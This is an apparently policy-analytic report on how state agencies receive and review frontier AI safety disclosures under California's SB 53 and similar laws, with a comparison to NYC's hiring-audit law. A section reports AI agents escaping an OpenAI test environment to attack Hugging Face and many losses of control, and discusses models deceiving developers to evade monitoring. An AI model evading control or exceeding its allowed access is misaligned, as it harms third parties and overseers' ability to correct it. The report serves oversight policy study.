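# Passive Filing and Active Review of Mandated AI Safety Disclosures

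## What frontier AI developers must disclose, and what reviewing it involves

Frontier AI disclosure laws require developers of the most powerful AI models to describe in writing how they handle the risk of a catastrophe, and to report certain accidents to the government. In the United States, individual states have passed these laws. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first. It became law in September 2025 with a start date of January 1, 2026, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) reported. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois has since enacted a third law on the same pattern, whose main duties begin in 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's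 *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) compares the three laws.

Before these laws, publication was voluntary and uneven. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom had requested, cited a 2024 scorecard in which 14 major developers averaged 31% for openness about how they reduce risks. The new laws require disclosures but contain much less about who must read them.

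That leaves two possible regimes. Under *passive filing*, a developer publishes a document or submits it to an agency, and no official has to assess it. Under *active review*, an agency must read disclosures on a schedule or according to set criteria, and can respond to them.

### The four documents

All three laws apply to frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The heavier duties fall on the *large frontier developer*, a company that develops such a model and, together with its affiliates, has annual revenue above $500 million. The laws are about catastrophic risk, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In these cases, the model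 might give expert help with a biological or other mass-casualty weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evade its developer's control.

Developers send their confidential filings to a different office in each state: the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES); New York's Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT); and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security.

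| Document | Who writes it | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | Standing document; the developer reviews it yearly and publishes material changes within 30 days | The public, on the developer's website |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | Before or at the release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | The public, on the developer's website |
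| Internal-use risk summary | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | The state agency, in confidence |
| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Within 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois | The state agency, in confidence; in Illinois also the attorney general |

The *frontier AI framework* is a developer's account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. It must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous, the safeguards that apply once a model reaches them, and the security of model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model). The developer must also comply with the framework it publishes.

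A *transparency report* accompanies each new model. Much of it is routine information, such as the release date and the languages the model supports. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It may include all this in the "system card", the technical document that companies commonly publish with a new model.

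The *internal-use risk summary* covers models used inside the company that built them. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain that such use deserves separate attention because staff often work with "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and because a company may let an internal system change code or launch training runs, which no outside customer could do. The state receives a summary of any assessment the developer has made, without the underlying test data. A short summary could therefore reflect either a low risk or a cursory assessment, and the agency would have to ask the developer which.

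A *critical safety incident report* is shorter still. It gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use was involved. Reportable events include theft of model weights or loss of control over a model, if either results in death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. The list also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and materially raises catastrophic risk. Every event on the list except deception involves harm that has already happened, so the theft of a model's weights would not be reportable if no one was injured or killed.

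### From receipt to response

Suppose a framework contains the sentence "We will not deploy a model above threshold X without safeguard Y." X is a score on a test of how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and Y is a filter that blocks requests for such help.

A developer meets its obligation by posting the framework on its own website, so the state agency has to retrieve it unless a rule requires developers to send it in. DIGIT may consider such a rule under New York State Senate's *Section 1429* (2026). With a dated copy on file, officials know that the framework exists and can check next year whether its wording has changed, but they do not yet know whether it is any good.

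A *completeness check* compares the framework with the statute's list of topics, which requires no training in machine learning. The invented sentence would count as covering thresholds and safeguards, but not internal use, because these laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. If no other passage covers internal use, the framework has a gap.

*Adequacy review* assesses whether the sentence is specific, consistent with the rest of the record, and sufficient for its purpose. A reviewer would want to know which test produces the score, who runs it, whether the filter must only be switched on or must have stopped some share of attempts in a trial, and whether the chief executive can waive the rule. The reviewer would also compare the sentence with other filings. If the transparency report for the newest model gives no score on the test, a reader cannot tell whether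 the promise applied to that model. If last year's framework had a lower X, the developer probably had to publish a justification for raising it, since material changes require one. All of this can be done from documents, but the reviewer must know what a good answer looks like.

*Verification* means testing a filing's claims, which can be specific and still false, against outside evidence, such as the logs of a weapons test, interviews with the people who ran it, or a repeat of the test by someone else. An inspector might learn that the company had tested an early version of the model and released a stronger one, or that engineers had turned a filter off for certain customers, neither of which would appear in the company's framework. Bommasani and colleagues draw a similar lesson from tobacco companies, which confirmed the harm of smoking in their own research while publicly campaigning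 to undermine the same findings. Yet Kwon and Casper found no independent verification mechanism in either the California or the New York law. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to the bill's digest in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), but legislators dropped the requirement. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require annual audits from 2028.

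The agency can *respond* after any of these steps, and the response need not be severe. Officials could request a missing topic in one line, or write to ask what a vague threshold means, much as staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission send a company a *comment letter* about its filing and expect a written reply. Broken promises can go to court. In California, a large frontier developer that fails to comply with its own framework risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue. In New York, the maximum for repeat violations is $3 million, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*.

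A vague framework is harder to punish than a broken commitment. California requires a framework to describe only how the developer "approaches" each topic, so the invented sentence might well pass even though it leaves X undefined. An adequacy review there could therefore find no violation and end with the reviewer asking what X means. The review may still be worthwhile, since a developer that answers has defined X. New York's wording is a little tighter, requiring the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*.

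### Duty, power and resources

Saying that an agency "reviews" filings can mean that it is required to review them, that it is allowed to, or that it has staff who do. In practice, one of these can be true without the others.

Officials with a duty to review a document breach a legal obligation if they leave it unread. If they have only a power to review it, they may choose whether to read it, and will do so when they have time. The California statute requires Cal OES to review incident reports from developers and permits it to review those from members of the public. New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) will apply the same rule to DIGIT.

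An official can also have a duty to review disclosures but very little power to act on them. Someone required to read a developer's summary may have no right to see the assessment it is based on or to insist on answers to questions. The official may then notice that something looks wrong but be unable to do anything about it.

Review also requires money and qualified staff. An agency that has a duty to review disclosures but nobody qualified to do it will sign off on them without assessing them. Bommasani and colleagues list "staff and resources to review reports" among the conditions under which incident reporting works well. They cite an estimate that administering and reviewing mandatory cyber incident reports would cost the federal cybersecurity agency billions of dollars over ten years. That system covers critical infrastructure nationwide, whereas very few companies meet the definition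 of a large frontier developer, so the estimate suggests that review can be expensive but is a poor guide to how much it would cost for frontier AI.

Under New York State Senate's *Section 1428* (2026), large frontier developers will share the cost of administering the RAISE Act, but the provision does not tie the money to reading any particular document. DIGIT could spend it on legitimate uses such as a reporting portal, a register of developers and the drafting of rules, and still have no one assigned to the internal-use risk summaries.

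A *minimal review duty* is the smallest legal obligation that would guarantee that someone reads a filing. It has a named reader, a deadline and a recorded result. Without the record, nobody can later distinguish a filing that an official read and found sound from one that no official opened.

### What disclosure is for, and who else is reading

Whether it matters that a disclosure goes unread depends on what it was supposed to achieve. California State Assembly staff described SB 53 as a very light-touch bill that relies on transparency to ensure safety and accountability. Transparency could do so in several ways, not all of which require an official to read the disclosures.

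One purpose of mandated disclosure is to deter carelessness. Drafting the framework may itself reveal that nobody at the company has defined one of its key terms. Managers also take more care because someone might check their statements and false ones carry a penalty. When documents are published, outsiders can supply much of this pressure. Bommasani and colleagues argue that when companies disclose their safety measures and third parties verify them, any company that falls short stands out, so all of them have a reason to improve. Official review would add to that pressure. Confidential filings are a weaker deterrent. If a developer comes to believe that nobody reads its summaries, its main remaining worries are a whistleblower or an investigation after an accident.

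Detecting danger is different because someone has to read the disclosures promptly. In SB 53's opening findings, legislators wrote that incident reports enable the government to "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" when dangerous capabilities emerge. The government can do none of this with a report it leaves unopened for six months. Most reportable incidents involve harm that has already occurred, so an early warning would be most likely to appear in the internal-use risk summary.

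Disclosure can also inform later policy, and filings don't have to be read right away for that purpose. A legislative aide who wants to know whether companies' thresholds are converging can read three years of frameworks in a week, or rely on an academic who has done so. When filings are confidential, an official has to extract the lessons. Beginning on January 1, 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly report with anonymized, aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, so an incident report that nobody had reviewed would be left out.

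Whether a document is public matters a great deal for each of these purposes. Frameworks and transparency reports can be read by people who have no statutory duty to review them. Bommasani and colleagues observe that journalists, academics and civil society groups are often the first to identify harms from technology, and they recommend that policy often favor public disclosure because government resources are limited. Rival developers have the expertise to spot a missing safeguard and a motive to point it out. However, a developer may redact passages to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, provided it describes and justifies the redactions where it can and keeps the full text for five years. It also doesn't have to answer journalists' questions. Still, someone competent will probably read a published framework even if every state official ignores it.

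All three states exempt the internal-use risk summary and the critical safety incident report from public-records requests, so outsiders cannot obtain them that way. California's legislators gave a serious reason for this, which is that the contents could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Outsiders cannot easily work out the contents by other means either. Kwon and Casper point out that a model on the market draws user complaints, press coverage, researchers' tests and scrutiny from competitors, while a model used only inside the company draws none of these. State officials may forward an incident report to other parts of government, but someone has to read it first to know that it is worth forwarding. In California and New York, the agency is the only outside recipient the law provides for, so if its staff do not read a confidential report, nobody outside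 the company does. Illinois will be a partial exception from 2028, when auditors hired by the developers gain access to internal material.

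## California: safety reports sent to the Office of Emergency Services

SB 53 requires California officials to review only one of the four documents that developers produce under it, the critical safety incident report. Officials do not have to read the frontier AI framework, the transparency report or the summary of risks from internal use. Developers must report so few kinds of event that the best-known AI accident of 2026, in which OpenAI's AI agents attacked another company's systems, probably did not require a report.

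### What officials must do with each document

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), as enacted, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. The developer does not need anyone's approval for the framework, and no agency has to collect, read or comment on it. The developer itself conducts the required yearly review of the framework. Officials have no role in transparency reports either.

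Under the codified section, available from Counsel Stack, Cal OES "shall review" incident reports from developers and "may review" those from members of the public. In a statute, this wording normally means that the agency must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. If an AI model broke into a company's systems, that company would usually count as a member of the public, so Cal OES could lawfully leave its report unread.

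SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident and requires Cal OES to review the reports. It does not define "review", set a deadline for it, or require the office to record its conclusions. An official who read the developer's short description of the event and filed it away would arguably have met this requirement.

Cal OES has no duty to review internal-use risk summaries. It must set up a confidential channel for receiving them and limit access to staff with "a specific need to know the information". The restriction is sensible because a summary might describe weaknesses that an attacker could use. But it is the only rule about who reads the summaries, so Cal OES could comply by storing them all securely and never opening one. The developer can also replace the default three-month schedule by notifying Cal OES in writing, and the statute does not require Cal OES to agree.

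| Document | What the state must do | What the state may do | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Nothing | Read it online; sue over a breach | The document, with any redactions |
| Transparency report | Nothing | Read it online; sue over a false statement | The document, with any redactions |
| Internal-use risk summary | Receive it securely and limit access | Read it | Nothing |
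| Incident report from a developer | Review it | Forward it to other parts of government | Anonymized totals, from 2027 |
| Incident report from the public | Provide a way to submit it | Review it and forward it | Anonymized totals, if Cal OES reviewed it |

Cal OES and the attorney general may forward incident reports and reports from whistleblowers to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after they "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, security and public safety. The provision does not mention internal-use summaries. The omission probably does not forbid Cal OES from showing one to a state public health laboratory, for example, but a cautious official could read the need-to-know rule as a reason not to.

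The annual report that Cal OES will send to the legislature and the governor has a similar gap. It covers only incidents the office has *reviewed*, so it can leave out a backlog of unread reports. The attorney general must produce a similar report about whistleblowers. Nobody has to produce one about internal-use summaries, and the public-records exemption prevents outsiders from requesting them. Unless legislators ask, they could go years without learning whether anyone at Cal OES has read any of the summaries.

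Cal OES could also end up with fewer incident reports to review. SB 53 allows the office to designate a federal reporting rule as a substitute for California's, provided the federal rule is at least roughly as strict. A developer that chose the substitute would satisfy California's incident-reporting requirements by following the federal rule, even if that rule did not require reports to California. For now the option is theoretical. As of September 2026, no federal law required AI companies to report dangerous incidents, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026).

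### Who can act on a bad filing

Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty under SB 53. The grounds are failing to publish or transmit a "compliant" document, making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow one's own framework. A framework that omits one of its ten required topics is not compliant, so a reader with a checklist could find a violation without knowing machine learning. False statements and broken commitments are much harder to establish because the evidence is usually inside the company. A developer also has a defense if it made a false statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable under the circumstances.

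The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports and report incidents, but the clause provides no penalty if they fail to do so.

The bigger difficulty is that Cal OES receives the confidential documents but can't sue over them, and it is the attorney general, who doesn't receive them, who can. Suppose an internal-use summary contradicts a developer's public framework. Before the attorney general could bring a case based on that summary, someone at Cal OES would have to read it, notice the contradiction, conclude that the need-to-know rule allows sharing, and send it to the attorney general's office, none of which SB 53 requires.

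Cal OES might also fail to notice a missing summary. SB 53 does not require developers to register with the state, so Cal OES has to work out which companies are large frontier developers, and what schedule each has chosen, before it can tell that a summary is late.

### Money and staff

SB 53 appropriates nothing for receiving or reviewing reports. It mentions funding only for CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster, whose section takes effect only if legislators fund it. Because of late amendments, the bill's fiscal analysis did not estimate what the new work would cost Cal OES.

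The governor later requested two positions and $618,000 a year for Cal OES in his 2026–27 budget proposal, along with eight positions and about $2.2 million for the Department of Justice, which the attorney general heads. It is unclear whether the final budget kept these sums, but the proposal shows that the administration expected the law to need dedicated staff.

It also described the Cal OES money as funding for reporting mechanisms. A reporting mechanism consists of a secure portal, storage for submissions, and someone to maintain both. Two employees could do that and still have time to read the submissions, but nothing in the description reserves time for reading. If the portal needed rebuilding or the office had to respond to a wildfire, staff could easily postpone reading the internal-use summaries, because the delay wouldn't break the law.

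The split between the two offices is understandable because investigations and lawsuits take a lot of work, but under the proposal four times as many people would work for the office that pursues violations as for the office that receives the documents in which a violation might first appear. The timing was also awkward, because developers' duties began in January 2026 and the fiscal year began in July. Unless Cal OES had money from elsewhere, it relied on existing staff for the first six months.

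### The first year of practice

Cal OES receives reports through a portal at the state's cybersecurity center. The center's staff would know what to ask about an incident such as the theft of model weights, but they may be less prepared to question a summary of whether a model could help someone culture a pathogen.

Cal OES has hired at least one specialist. Michael Chen, a co-author of *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on implementing SB 53, has since moved there from the University of Oxford. The office expected to add two positions, so one person who already knows the field could make a big difference to how well it reads the safety reports. But it would lose his expertise if he left, and the moves of other contributors suggest that could easily happen. *Trust but Verify* notes that another co-author now works at Anthropic and a member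 of its advisory group now works at OpenAI.

There is no public count of the reports Cal OES has received, and the first annual report is not due until January 2027. A low number in that report could mean that developers had few accidents, that they had many accidents that fell outside the definition, or that Cal OES had not yet reviewed what they sent.

More is known about what happened to the public documents. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by failing to follow its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's internal system for classifying risks. OpenAI disputed the Midas Project's claim and told Fortune that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety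 laws, including SB 53."

The Midas Project made its complaint within about a week of the model's release, faster than most government offices would manage. This is some evidence that outsiders can do much of the reading when documents are public, a view Bommasani and colleagues share. However, the group had no way to get the question settled. OpenAI did not owe it a written explanation, and the attorney general did not have to investigate the complaint or explain a decision not to. No state enforcement action over the release is publicly known as of early December 2026. The attorney general's staff may have investigated privately and found no violation, or they may never have looked. Either way, other developers have learned nothing about how the state interprets a commitment in a framework.

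A duty to review frameworks would have required an official to compare the same documents and reach a view. If the official could also send the company questions, they could have asked which safeguards OpenAI thought its framework required for this model, and why. The outcome might still have been the same, because OpenAI might have been right.

### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions) escaped from an OpenAI test environment onto the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the California Attorney General's Office filed against OpenAI in November. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public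 Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* puts the number of agents at about 700.

This looks like exactly the kind of event that a law on catastrophic AI risk should bring to the government's attention. Yet CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) points out that SB 53 sets a high bar for reporting, and that advocates of stricter regulation want to lower it to cover such attacks. The problem becomes clear when one compares the attack with each kind of critical safety incident:

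- **Loss of control** of a model, like unauthorized access to its weights, counts only if someone is killed or injured. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody has reported that anyone was hurt.
- **Harm from a catastrophic risk** includes harm from a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human supervision, which describes the events of July quite well. But nobody has reported harm on anything like the scale of the law's thresholds, which are 50 people killed or seriously injured or $1 billion in property damage. A fall in a company's share price would not count towards the $1 billion, because SB 53 excludes lost equity value.
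- **Deception of the developer** requires no injury, but the model must have used "deceptive techniques" to get around controls or monitoring, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The best argument that SB 53 required OpenAI to report the attack is based on deception. Agents that leave a closed test environment have got around a control, and a model that can break into another company's systems might well be able to do something worse. But SB 53 does not define deceptive techniques. OpenAI could argue that the agents exploited a weakness in a badly built environment without deceiving anyone, or that the attack did not demonstrate a greater risk of mass casualties. A reviewer might reject both arguments, but the developer first decides whether to file, and if it doesn't, the reviewer has no report to assess.

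Governor Newsom's office seems to have concluded that the definition was too narrow. His executive order of September 18 asked for recommendations on changing it to include "loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack", as Random Lengths News reported. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology recommends updates to definitions every year, but only for "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". That annual review would not have led the department to reconsider what counts as an incident.

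Incident reports are confidential, so OpenAI could have filed one without the public knowing, but only once it knew what had happened. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. The state alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped and were misusing other organizations' resources. The 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, so a company that monitors its agents poorly has less to report.

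An internal-use risk summary offered a better chance of an early warning. A framework must describe how the developer manages the risks of using its own models, including the risk that one will circumvent oversight. A knowledgeable reader of a summary in the spring of 2026 might have asked who was watching OpenAI's agents during tests, and how quickly anyone would notice if one reached the internet. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI later admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. Other companies may have similar weaknesses. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, 2026).

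It is uncertain what follow-up questions from Cal OES would have achieved. SB 53 does not define "internal use", so OpenAI might have taken the view that a model under test was not in use. The statute also gives Cal OES no express power to demand answers. If OpenAI had given a confident but wrong answer, a reader would have needed evidence from the test environment to discover the error, and that kind of verification goes well beyond reading reports.

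Whistleblowers were another possible source of information. An employee whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents can report a "specific and substantial danger" to the attorney general before an accident happens, and SB 53 forbids the company from retaliating. The state now accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

### What the attorney general found out

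The state learned much more once it started to investigate. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the attack in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. His office was also monitoring AI companies' compliance with California law more broadly (California Attorney General's Office, 2026, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*).

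By the time Bonta sued on November 16, OpenAI had told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to NPR, the state says this was more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found. IBTimes UK notes that the self-reported figure does not mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Still, the disclosure suggests that direct questions from an office with subpoena power can produce information that public scrutiny and the duty to publish had not revealed.

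The state claims that OpenAI responded to the subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties, and that it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI told NPR that it had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office, and that the lawsuit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. No court has ruled on the allegations. If the state's account is accurate, a Cal OES official with no subpoena power could expect even less from a reluctant company.

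The lawsuit rests on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, both general laws that long predate SB 53. The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, while the maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. The caption of the complaint does not cite SB 53, but this does not mean that OpenAI complied with it. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful business practices, so a breach of another statute can support a claim under it. As of early December 2026, no penalty under SB 53's enforcement clause is publicly known.

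### Proposals for closer checking

Besides addressing the definition of an incident, the September executive order directed the Government Operations Agency, in consultation with Cal OES, to recommend how independent organizations could verify frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments, and how evaluators could be placed inside the companies. It also told the agency to speed up implementation of SB 813 and AB 1405, two new laws on AI auditors.

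The Carnegie report came out on November 10, while that work was under way. Ziosi and co-authors, with Scott Singer as lead writer, describe SB 53 as a "trust but verify" law, under which California trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies have the power to check the companies' claims. But the statute provides much less for verification than for trust, and gives Cal OES no right to inspect a company or see the assessment behind a summary. The state's best means of checking a claim so far has been the attorney general's subpoena, which came after the harm had occurred.

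The Carnegie report treats the law as unfinished. It calls for California to strengthen the organizations that evaluate AI systems and to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It also identifies three early choices that will shape how the state manages risk for years. The first, which companies the rules should cover, affects how many filings there are to read. The second, how detailed frameworks should be, determines how much information reviewers have. Cal OES could publish guidance on this, but SB 53 expressly authorizes it to make regulations only about federal substitutes for incident reporting, so it might struggle to enforce a higher standard. The third is how to triage incident reports by urgency. Triage only works if someone looks at every report soon after it arrives, and SB 53 sets no deadline for that.

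The state published its own recommendations, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on November 18. They propose that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, and that companies undergo independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). State standards would make filings easier to assess. At present, a reviewer can ask whether a company has kept the promises in its framework, but has no official measure of whether those promises were good enough.

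Private auditors would do most of the checking. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state would license them and could revoke the license of one that lacked independence or technical skill. Under the recommendations, the state would also consider assigning auditors to evaluations itself, so that companies would no longer choose their own. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs. An auditor that depends on a company for its next contract has a reason to be lenient, and state assignment would remove much of that reason.

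These proposals could do far more than a duty to read, because auditors could examine evidence that never appears in a filing. But the state would still need people who can understand an auditor's findings, decide what to do about them, and judge whether the auditor is competent enough to keep its license. Judging an auditor's competence takes much the same expertise as judging a framework.

The recommendations would also expand the range of incidents that developers must report and cut the deadline for reporting a critical one from 15 days to 48 hours. These changes would close the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed. They would probably also send Cal OES many more reports, given that OpenAI alone has admitted to more than 80 losses of control. The changes require legislation, which lawmakers can introduce from December 7. CalMatters' list of the recommendations does not include a deadline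 for Cal OES to read the reports.

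## New York City's hiring-algorithm law: enforcement that waits for complaints

SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, so there is little evidence yet of how well California officials read what developers send them. New York City has a longer record with a different kind of AI. Since July 2023, it has enforced Local Law 144, which requires employers to publish audits of the software they use to select job applicants. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported on that enforcement. The Comptroller's auditors had reread disclosures that city officials had already checked, and found far more problems than the officials had.

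### What employers must publish

The law covers automated employment decision tools, meaning software that uses machine learning or similar methods to score, rank or classify candidates for a job or promotion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and notify candidates that it uses the tool. Penalties run up to $1,500 per violation per day.

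The bias audit consists mostly of calculating "impact ratios". The auditor works out how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool advances 50% of men and 40% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.8. Under a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a possible sign of discrimination and justifies a closer look.

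Local Law 144 itself sets no minimum ratio. According to city guidance summarized in Mondaq's *New York City Releases New Guidance* (2023), employers do not have to act on a bias audit's findings. An employer could publish a terrible result, keep using the tool and still comply with the law, although it might face a lawsuit under discrimination law. The law's effect therefore depends heavily on what other people do with the disclosures.

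The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law but does not collect the audits. Employers post them on their own websites, and there is no central register, so an official who wants to read them has to search for them.

### Why a missing audit does not prove a breach

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) tested whether a job seeker could find these documents. They started with employers that had recently hired Cornell University graduates, added leading internship providers and employers from a pilot study, and removed those based far from New York. They then drew a random sample of 391 from the remaining 511. In October and November 2023, a group of 155 students searched these employers' websites and job listings, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then verified the results and invited employers to correct them.

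Only 18 of the 391 employers (5%) had posted a bias audit, and 13 (3%) had posted a notice to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice. The sample leans towards professional jobs, so the rates may differ elsewhere in the labor market.

Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, so the study does not show that about 95% of these employers were breaking it. Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other factors, including human judgment. Two employers could buy identical software and only one would need an audit, because the other gives slightly more weight to interviews than to the software's output, and nobody outside either company can see how it weighs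 them.

A missing audit therefore has many possible explanations. The employer may not use such a tool, or may have concluded that its tool falls outside the law. It may never have heard of the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have posted the audit somewhere obscure. It may also have commissioned an audit and withheld the results because it disliked them. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that have complied but cannot tell how many have not. When the researchers contacted employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said, perhaps correctly, that the law did not apply to them.

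The audits that employers published looked surprisingly good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios across 13 distinct reports below 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fell below 0.8, and several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

Employers have a financial reason to withhold unfavorable audits. The researchers put the theoretical maximum penalty for not complying at $547,500 a year, and an employer pays that only if the city acts. A published ratio of 0.6 could help a plaintiff win a discrimination case that costs the employer much more. If employers respond to this incentive, the worst audits are the least likely to be published, and an official who reads only published audits will miss them.

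Publication has increased since then. Gerchick et al. (2025) collected 44 bias audit reports that were public as of early November 2024. Nobody knows how many employers use tools that the law covers, so even this figure can't be turned into a compliance rate.

### Waiting for complaints

The department could have asked employers how they used their tools, but it relied mainly on complaints. Sources disagree about how much choice it had. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives the department no proactive investigatory powers. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the Comptroller's auditors concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely used it. The department may well need evidence from inside a company to prove that the law covers it, but officials can read the company's public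 website without special powers.

Complaints work well as a trigger for enforcement when the people affected can tell that something has gone wrong, as unpaid workers can. But a rejected job applicant usually doesn't know whether software scored her, how much the score counted, or whether the software's bias audit was any good.

Vilda Vera Mayuga, then the department's commissioner, told the City Council in June 2025 that the department had not received a significant number of complaints. National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that it received "very few" from July 2023 to June 2025, the period covered by the Comptroller's audit.

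Some complaints may never have reached the department. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's general helpline, and DLA Piper reports that 75% of them were misdirected. Timko and Schmidt recount that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer supposedly breaking the law. The department had not investigated why it received so few complaints, yet it told the auditors that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. A lack of complaints is weak support for that view if most calls are misdirected.

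The department also had few resources for this work. The commissioner testified that it was not an expert in AI or discrimination, and that the previous city administration had given it no new resources to fill the gap (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She described its approach as "education-first", which is a reasonable way to introduce an unfamiliar law but gives employers little reason to worry about the quality of what they post.

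### Two readings of the same disclosures

The department did review some disclosures without waiting for complaints. It looked at 32 companies that publications from Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, had already identified as having posted bias audits.

City officials found one instance of non-compliance among the 32 companies. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies' audits and found at least 17 potential instances, according to DLA Piper. Timko and Schmidt report that these concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of those who performed them, the data and methods, and public posting.

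Both groups looked at the same disclosures, so the difference came mainly from how they read them. The department had a formal "Enforcement Workbook" for investigations and an arrangement to get technical help from the city's Office of Technology and Innovation. The auditors found that the department's reviewers had not used the workbook or consulted the technology office when deciding whether there were violations. A better review would have required staff time, but the city already had the procedure and at least some of the expertise.

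The 17 problems were potential violations, and nobody has publicly established how many were real. The Comptroller's staff were looking for things the department had missed, which may have made them stricter, and one company could account for several of them. But even if three-quarters of the 17 were false alarms, the staff would still have found about four violations where the department found one.

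A completeness check alone would probably have caught some of the missed problems. National Law Review suggests that the department's review criteria did not cover all of the law's requirements, and a better checklist would fix that. Judging an audit's methods is adequacy review, which requires someone who understands the statistics. An auditor's independence may be even harder to establish, because the published summary might not show a financial tie to the employer.

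These 32 companies can't be used to estimate how common violations are across the city. The department chose companies that had posted audits, so its review could not have found an employer that used a covered tool and posted nothing. The gap also doesn't measure how much discrimination a better review would have prevented, since an employer can comply fully while using a biased tool.

The case is a warning for the design of a review duty. The department read the disclosures and recorded a result, which is most of what a minimal review duty would require, but it still seems to have missed most of the problems. The record was valuable, though, because it let the Comptroller show that city officials had looked at the same companies and missed violations, rather than only count the violations.

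### What changed after the audit

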